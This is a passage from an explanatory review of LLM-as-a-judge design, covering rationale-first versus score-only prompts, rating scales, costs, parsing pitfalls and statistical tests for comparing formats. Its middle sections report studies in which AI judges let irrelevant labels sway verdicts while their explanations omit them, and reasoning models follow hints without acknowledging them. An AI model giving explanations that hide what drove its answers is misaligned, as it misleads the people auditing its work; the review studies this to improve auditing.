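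The task and the metric both differ between the two sets of experiments, so their effects are harder to separate. The pairwise benchmarks contain many questions with a correct answer, while the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste. The o3-mini results suggest that the task matters, since more effort helped the same model on two translation pairs but not on summaries. But the judging method also differed, since the model listed errors for translations and gave direct scores for summaries.

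The conclusion can depend on the metric even within one task. DeepSeek-R1's scores for individual English–German translations correlated much less closely with human scores than DeepSeek-V3's. But when Larionov and colleagues used the scores to rank whole translation systems, the two judges were almost equally accurate (90.8% and 90.4%), perhaps because errors on individual translations cancelled out.

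A direct test would have the same judges choose between pairs of SummEval summaries and give numeric scores to mathematics answers, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning should help on mathematics in both formats if the task matters most, and with choices on both tasks if the metric matters most.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran part of this test with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 gave numeric marks to answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from mathematics to Chinese. Each model graded at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with a rubric that included the official answer where one existed. Changing the effort moved a judge's average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks, but higher effort made the marks more repeatable. When Luna graded the same answer again, the standard deviation was 8.0% of full marks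 at low effort and 3.8% at high effort.

Lin then changed the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement between the judges (intraclass correlation) from 0.888 to 0.628, raised marks by 7.4% of the maximum and made reasoning effort matter again. The experiment had no human graders, so it does not show whether more effort brought the marks closer to human ones.

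Reasoning seems to matter more when the judge has no reference answer, both in the tests by Yamauchi and colleagues on EvalBiasBench and in the pairwise tests by Jayarao and colleagues. In the latter, giving the 4B judge a reference answer with reasoning off raised its accuracy by 8.6 points on mathematics and coding and by 10.3 points on Chat Hard, about half the gain from reasoning.

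## Whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the score

A judge can write a sensible rationale, give the score that follows from it, and still leave out what decided the score. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that attach irrelevant labels to answers. Nearly all of these experiments had the judge choose between two answers, so they don't measure numeric scores.

### Three claims about a rationale

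Someone who calls a rationale "the judge's reasoning" could mean any of three things, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The rationale is plausible | Ask a reader whether the reasons make sense and support the score |
| The rationale influenced the score | Replace or edit the rationale and see whether the score changes |
| The rationale names what influenced the score | Change a suspected influence, then check whether the score changes and whether the rationale mentions it |

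A rationale-first prompt makes the second claim possible, because the model computes the score from everything it has already written, but it does nothing to ensure that the third is true.

Suppose someone adds a line to the football prompt saying that an award-winning journalist wrote the summary. In the earlier example, without this line, nine rationales in ten mentioned the error about Merson and the mean score was 1.84. With the line, only two in ten mention it (mean score 1.6) and the other eight praise the prose (mean score 4), so the overall mean rises to 0.2×1.6 + 0.8×4 = 3.52. (These numbers are invented.)

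Each score still follows from its rationale, and editing the rationale would change the score. But the journalist label raised the mean score by 1.68 points, and no rationale mentions the journalist. Someone who reads a single run sees praise for clear prose followed by a 4, and has no reason to suspect that the label affected the score.

A judge's verdict can contradict its written reasons even when the reasons come first. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to list reasons and then choose between two answers. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its reasons.

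### Labels that change verdicts

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a made-up line about who wrote each text, or when. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dating one answer 2025 and the other 1950 had a larger effect (72% against 42%).

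The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. A date could be a legitimate reason to distrust a factual answer, but an accurate explanation would then have to mention it.

A larger study, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges and more kinds of label. The shift in this selection of results is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text after the labels swapped:

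| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 0 | 25% |

The labels mentioned in an explanation were a poor guide to which labels influenced the score. An auditor who searched the explanations for labels would miss the large effect of dates on Claude 3 Haiku's scores and would wrongly suspect that ethnicity influenced the scores from Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

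In both studies, the prompt asked for the verdict and then the reason, so the explanations came too late to affect the choice. A 2025 Anthropic report, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, covers models that reason before answering, though they were answering questions rather than judging. The experimenters added a hint about the answer to the prompt. As Marioriyad and colleagues describe the result, the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning. Putting the reasons first is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

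### Collecting evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a stricter procedure would help. Five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

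The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extraction program. In other runs, they reversed the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges, or showed reversed labels and corrected them after the judge had answered. A run without labels served as the baseline.

One set of measures tracks whether verdicts move towards the summary that the label favours. Another examines the explanations, but only in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Software converts each explanation into a numerical representation of its meaning and checks whether this is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label.

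They compared three procedures:

- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Structured:** the prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, and can't change them later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

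The ranges cover the five judges:

| Result | Direct | Structured | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Explanations that echoed a superficial change of style | 30–67% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The last row comes from adversarial tests that altered how one summary was written without altering its content.

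Structured prompting helped judges recognise ties, but only until labels appeared. It also produced explanations that echoed the style changes at least as often as the direct procedure did. However, the printed version of the structured prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so its failure is weak evidence against rationale-first prompts.

The evidence-first procedure was the most stable, but many of its verdicts were ties, and a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels. Ties were usually the right answer for these pairs, so a harder test would be whether labels affect the verdicts when one summary is moderately better. The procedure changes the order, requires quotations and adds numeric scores, so it isn't clear which of these changes helps.

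The label results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Under the direct procedure, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 for 550 of the 1,000 pairs when there were no labels, and for all 1,000 when there were labels, whether or not they were reversed. The other four judges also chose summary 1 more often under both label arrangements. The labels therefore affected the verdicts, but the judges were not simply following them. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called about 98% of pairs ties despite the labels.

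Explanations followed the label in about 43% of same-verdict cases for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three judges. An explanation unrelated to either label could be closer to the favoured label about half the time by chance, and the measure doesn't compare these explanations with ones written without labels. So even 43% doesn't establish that labels shaped the wording.

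The reported change in wording is also suspect. Tapwal and colleagues define the distance between two explanations as

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are their numerical representations. They report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In the style tests, the distances were a more believable 0.08 to 0.28.

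Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summarisation, reported no confidence intervals and did not repeat the tests with different random seeds. They also note that the explanation measures depend on the scoring software and that people have not validated them.

### Model reasons beside human reasons

If a judge's reasons matched those of a human rater, one might trust its score more. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, tested this with numeric scores. Seven models and a certified examiner scored 30 emails by American students of Chinese from 0 to 6 and explained each score. The researchers measured how similar each model's rationale was to the examiner's, with 1 as the maximum:

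| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa with the examiner | Similarity, same score | Similarity, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

(The table omits Gemini 2.0, which had only one essay in the last column.)

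Hua and colleagues write that the rationales were more similar when the scores matched, but their figures show the opposite for every model here except Gemini 1.5. These differences are small and each average covers only 10 to 19 essays, so they may be noise. GPT-4o agreed best with the examiner's scores, yet its rationales resembled the examiner's much less than o1's did. The comparison is also crude because Hua and colleagues first deleted all Chinese characters from the rationales, which removed any phrases quoted from the students' emails.

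Wang and colleagues compared individual reasons instead of overall wording. They split human explanations of a choice between two answers into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the length limit". Each model listed its five main reasons and then its verdict, and another model counted how many of the human points appeared in the list. The best of the 19 models recovered about 40% of them.

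OpenAI's o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3 but recovered almost 50% fewer of the reasons that humans had written down. Recovering few of these reasons doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because it may have found valid reasons that the humans left out. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore trains judges on whether their arguments are valid and well supported, without requiring them to match a reference explanation.

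### What an auditor can find in a rationale

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asked for adverts for something called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly preferred response B, so nobody could have told the two judges apart from their verdicts alone. But in its written reasons, o3-mini credited B for saying its adverts were under 100 characters and criticised A for not mentioning the limit, and it gave no sign of having checked the length of either.

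Rationales can also show that a judge is getting worse while its accuracy holds up. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge only to reach the right verdict, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for human-like reasons cut this share to 0.05% and raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1%.

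An auditor can use a rationale to find a judge's mistakes even if it leaves out what drove the score. If a judge writes in its rationale for the football summary that Merson came on as a substitute, anyone can check the article and find the mistake. An auditor can also find a misread rubric, as when Claude and DeepSeek applied opposite ideas of complexity to one story. But a hidden influence may leave no false statement to find, so to detect one, an auditor has to change the suspected influence and run the judge again.

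Coherence is a much poorer sign of quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 12 judges wrote a rationale and then chose between two answers or declared a tie, in seven languages. For a sample in three of the languages, people read only the rationales and guessed the verdicts. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from only 2%. Most of the mistaken verdicts therefore had rationales that clearly supported them.

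Rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the human reasoning by an automated measure, compared with 36% to 39% for correct verdicts. This gap is a weak warning sign, and an auditor would need human reasons for the same items to notice it. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may have been reasonable disagreements, since only one annotator labelled each pair.

### How reviewers respond to the reasons

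*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect AI suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept correct ones and reject incorrect ones.

Explanations don't always have this effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* also proposes that explanations may help when people trust the AI too little and would otherwise ignore good advice.

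In the most relevant experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI rater to label 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. The rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the humans did better (71.3% against 60.5%), so the researchers gave those sentences to people.

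They then varied what the human raters could see. The raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, but not when they saw only its search results and selected quotations. Showing only the search results and quotations also raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%, from 89.3% when the humans had no help. The explanation may not be the only cause of the overreliance, because the label and confidence score also reveal the AI's conclusion.

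Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that asking people to review an AI's proposed decision anchors them to it. If a developer then uses the reviewed decisions to calibrate a judge, the judge's original errors can carry over into the standard meant to catch them.

The benefit of showing evidence may not last. As raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the displays that steered them most strongly towards the AI's answer made them less accurate.

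## Choosing and testing a format for an evaluation pipeline

A developer with a detailed rubric should usually start with a score-only prompt and ask for reasons only if doing so brings the scores closer to existing human labels. The model, the rating scale and the detail in the prompt can matter as much as the format.

### Sixty judge designs

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs on one task, using every combination of ten reasoning models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions), an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified correct answer. It then marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect instead of giving it a numeric score.

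All 60 designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate on the 600 items. More detailed prompts hardly changed the accuracy, but they changed the kind of mistake. Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. The last two columns follow from the published error counts, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
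|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Instructions and four examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Principles, steps and 14 examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

With the longest prompt, judges accepted 81 fewer wrong answers than with the minimal prompt but rejected 150 more correct ones. Length may not be the cause, because the longest prompt also set a stricter standard, telling judges to reject an answer with a critical error in its reasoning even if the final answer looked plausible. And where at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, so a strict judge that was alone in detecting a real flaw would be counted as wrong.

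Two designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 4.1% of all items and on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones, where fewer than 90% of the designs agreed. The second figure is high partly because the researchers selected those items for disagreement between designs. Leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was grading answers from a model in its own family.

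Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low had no significant effect on accuracy (96.5% against 96.4%) or leniency (69.2% against 66.9%). This is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because the judges already had the correct answer and low effort still allows some reasoning. The published prompts also specify only a score or verdict as output, so the study can't be used to rank score-only against rationale-first prompts.

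The researchers recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low effort where possible. This advice is reasonable for a task with an answer key but less convincing for subjective ratings. When the same models rated the toxicity of sentences, the longest prompts raised agreement with people from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941. GPT-4o's agreement fell by much more than that when Yamauchi and colleagues removed its criteria.

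### The rating scale

The choice of rating scale also affected the judges' accuracy in the toxicity test. The judges used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and the researchers converted every score to the 1–7 range. The judges' average scores were off by 0.31 points on the −3 to 3 scale, compared with 0.13 on the 1 to 7 scale, probably because zero looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence, although a harmless sentence should get −3. For one judge, changing only the scale moved the average score by 0.93 points.

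Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six datasets on three scales. The judges gave only a number, with thinking off. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average score:

| Scale | All items | Summaries (SummEval) | Chat answers (MT-Bench) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
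|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and 0–10 did worst, but 0–10 did best on chat answers. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, so I would not read much into the differences within a column. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small. That lead can't come from having fewer scores to choose from, because everyone could give fractional scores. The students used all three scales too, so the scale may have changed their ratings as well as the judges'.

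In the sentiment and toxicity tests, however, the two finer scales had a lower average error (0.44 points) than the two coarser ones (0.55). Rounding probably explains part of that gap, since the human averages contained fractions that a whole number from 1 to 7 can't match.

Neither result justifies switching scales halfway through a project. Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores across the three scales and found an average agreement of 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for chat answers. A scale of 0 to 5 is a sensible default because a rubric can describe every point on it and each whole-number score is normally a single token.

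### Six options and their costs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 summaries to score and each prompt is 1,000 tokens long. A bare score takes 5 tokens including punctuation, a rationale takes 150 and a hidden reasoning trace takes 1,500. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. (All of these numbers are assumptions, and real traces vary enormously.)

The costs below are multiples of the cost of one direct score. They depend on whether the provider charges for the prompt once or for every sample drawn from it.

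| Option | Output tokens | Cost, prompt charged once | Cost, prompt charged per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean over token probabilities | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five direct scores, averaged | 250,000 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| One rationale, then a score | 1,550,000 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Five rationales, averaged | 7,750,000 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Direct scores, then reasoning on the hardest 20% | 3,060,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

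Reasoning on every item would take about 15 million output tokens and cost 8.3 times as much as one direct score.

**One direct score** needs only a rubric and a model that follows the instruction to print a number. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, a rationale did not improve a single score from GPT-4o under greedy decoding. This option works best when the developer reports averages over many items, because random errors on individual items largely cancel, though averaging does not remove a judge's consistent severity.

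**A mean score weighted by token probabilities** costs no more than a printed score, but the provider has to expose the probabilities and the judge must not reason before scoring. It is most useful for separating answers that would otherwise tie. Weighting made some Qwen judges much worse, so the developer should compare it with the printed score before adopting it.

When the token probabilities are hidden, the pipeline can instead average **several direct scores**, sampled at a temperature above zero. Averaging five raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores even with a full rubric. Further samples soon add little, since halving the sampling error takes four times as many. Five direct scores use few output tokens, but they cost almost three times as much as one rationale if the provider charges for the prompt every time.

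**One rationale followed by a score** makes sense when nobody can write good criteria in advance, or when a person will read the rationales to find misread instructions. The score may depend on whatever the rationale happens to mention.

Sampling **several rationales** per item reduces this risk. The large gains that Chiang and Lee reported in 2023 came from averaging 20 samples. When GPT-4o judged without criteria or a reference answer, five rationales still did better than five direct scores. Because each extra rationale adds to the cost, this option suits a few hundred important items better than a nightly run over 10,000.

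**Reasoning only on hard items** is for tasks with steps to check, such as mathematics and code. It needs a way to find the hard items, either a trained router or a simpler rule, such as picking the items on which repeated direct scores disagree. (The simpler rule would need its own test, and the extra samples would add to the cost in the table.)

The benefit may also depend on the judge. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, inserted failures into AI coding sessions and had models rate them with severity rubrics, using 2,904 sessions. A high thinking setting substantially improved small and mid-tier judges, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, but left frontier judges essentially unchanged. Apollo Research suggests this may be because its output format already required every judge to write an extensive structured rationale.

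Mixing two modes can distort a comparison of numeric scores. Suppose reasoning lowers scores by half a point on average, and the router sends 40% of system A's answers to the reasoning mode but 20% of system B's. System A's average score then drops 0.1 points more than system B's, even if the two systems are equally good. To correct for this, the developer can score a sample of answers in both modes and estimate the offset.

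The difference in cost between models can be larger than any of these differences. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested prompts designed to reduce bias in judges that choose between two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same strategy at about $0.015. At those prices, evaluating 10,000 items would cost about $10 with Gemini and $150 with Claude.

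### Details that can undo the format

Software can reverse the order of the score and the reasons without anyone noticing. If a program sorts JSON fields alphabetically before sending the schema to the model, "rating" comes before "rationale", and a rationale-first prompt becomes a score-first one. Reading some raw replies will reveal the change.

Requiring JSON may affect the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* describes earlier work by Tam and colleagues in which structured output tended to harm open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. A judge that has to reason at length can instead write plain text and put the score on a marked final line.

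A cap on output length is riskier when the rationale comes first, because a judge that reaches the cap during its rationale never gives a score. On some services, hidden reasoning also counts towards the cap, so a judge can reach it and return an empty answer. With a score-first prompt and no hidden reasoning, the same cap would cut off only the end of the explanation.

The missing scores are unlikely to be a random sample. In tests by Larionov and colleagues, o3-mini tended to write more when it gave a translation a lower score. If other judges do the same, a cap on reply length removes a larger share of the bad items than of the good ones, and dropping the incomplete replies raises the average score. It is better to rerun those items with a higher cap and report how many there were.

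Parsing errors can also look like an effect of the format. Suppose a judge writes "The summary has 1 minor error. Rating: 4" and the program records the first digit it finds. It records a 1 instead of a 4, and the rationale-first prompt seems to have made the judge harsher. A score-only reply contains no other digits, so the same program would read it correctly. The program should look for the labeled rating, reject anything outside the scale and save the full reply.

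Handling the failures is a separate decision. Replacing them with random scores, as Bavaresco and colleagues did, penalises a judge for formatting as well as judgment. If you drop each format's failures separately, you compare the formats on different items. I would retry each failure once, publish each format's failure rate, and compare scores only on items where both formats produced a score. If failures would stop the real pipeline, they should also count against the format in the final decision.

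Once the developer has chosen a format, every system under comparison has to be scored with the same judge model version, reasoning setting, temperature, number of samples, scale, prompt and parsing program. If any of these changes, the developer has to rescore the old outputs. Rescoring a fixed set of a few hundred saved outputs after every update will show early whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

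The developer also has to choose the format before seeing which system wins. Otherwise it is too easy to justify picking the format that favours their own model.

### Testing two formats on the same items

To find out whether asking for reasons before the score helps, the developer can score the same human-labelled items under both formats. The developer first has to decide what counts as a correct score. For a filter that passes summaries rated 4 or above, a score is correct if it and the human rating are both 4 or above, or both below 4.

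Most items don't help determine which format is better, because both formats get them right or both get them wrong. Suppose the formats differ in correctness on 12% of items, with only the rationale-first score right on 8% of all items and only the direct score right on 4%. The true gain from the rationale is then four percentage points.

With $d$ as the share of items on which correctness differs and $g$ as the gain, the number of items needed is approximately

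$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With $d = 0.12$ and $g = 0.04$, the required sample size is about 590 items.

Using different items for each format would be much less efficient, because separate samples differ in difficulty by chance. Scoring the same items with both formats removes that source of noise. With separate samples, if the true accuracies were 80% and 84%, the developer would need about 1,450 labelled items per format, or 2,900 in all, to detect the difference.

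On 590 items, a typical result would be 47 on which only the rationale-first score is right and 24 on which only the direct score is. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only those 71 items:

$$\frac{(47 - 24)^2}{47 + 24} \approx 7.5$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The estimated gain from the rationale is 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.7). The developer can be fairly confident that the rationale helps, but not that the gain is large enough to justify the added cost.

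Detecting a smaller gain takes far more labelled items, about 2,350 for a gain of two points if the formats still differ on 12% of items. Most teams probably have closer to 100, which is enough to reliably detect only gains of about ten points or more. A non-significant result on 100 items therefore doesn't show that the formats are equivalent.

Several things can make the test misleading:

- Some of the differences between formats may be ordinary variation between runs. Running one format twice shows how much.
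- Related items carry less information than independent ones. If 16 summaries come from each article, as in SummEval, the analysis has to treat the article as the unit.
- Testing all six options means 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by luck. The developer can pick a winner on one set of items and confirm it on another.

When the numeric score itself matters, counting correct scores discards information. The developer can compare the formats' average squared error or correlation with human ratings, and use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference. The bootstrap draws a new set of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, keeps both formats' scores for each item together, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. Reporting the average score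 under each format also shows any change in severity.

If the scores will be used as rewards in training, people also need to check the trained model's outputs, because high scores from a reasoning judge don't necessarily mean that the outputs are better.

### Google's advice on auditing a judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises checking that a judge gives the same scores when it repeats an evaluation, comparing it with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and using more than one judge.

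To check repeatability, Google recommends scoring the same output several times and calculating the variance. It treats large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. That is a good first guess, but scores can also vary under a clear rubric when the judge writes a new rationale on every run. Norman and colleagues found judges that were repeatable but biased, so low variance does not guarantee accuracy.

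Correcting agreement for chance matters most when nearly all the test items are good. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports judges that recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of wrong ones. If 90% of the outputs in a test set were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the labels 89% of the time, slightly less than a program that approves everything, and its kappa would be only 0.25.

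*Build an expert judge*, a separate Google guide from Chrome for Developers, suggests aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61. Any single threshold is a rough target, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. I would also report the share of bad outputs the judge catches, because the developer needs to know which errors remain.

One idea in the third part of the guidance is to give each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. This advice conflicts with RAND's finding that judges did better with one whole rubric than with separate criteria, so it needs testing on the task at hand.

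The other idea is to run at least two different models on the same output. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If repeated runs of one judge had a correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them would leave 84% of the original variance. Averaging three different models with a correlation of 0.3 would leave 53%. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show why ensembling judges could beat resampling, as Apollo Research found. In the sentiment and toxicity tests, averaging three different models cut the bias by about 35% to 37% compared with a single judge, and using more than three helped little more.

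Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends combining verdicts with less weight on judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Repeated runs can still be useful for alerts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were real failures. The team then required all repeated runs to fail an output before flagging it, chose a model separately for each evaluator and softened the rubrics. After these changes, 49% of flags were real failures.

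A rule that requires unanimity will also miss more failures, so Russell used a second test set, made up of egregious failures. All 21 evaluators still caught every case. The three changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown, and catching every egregious failure is only weak evidence that the evaluators would catch subtle ones. To test that, the developer would need a third set, made up of borderline cases that people have labelled.
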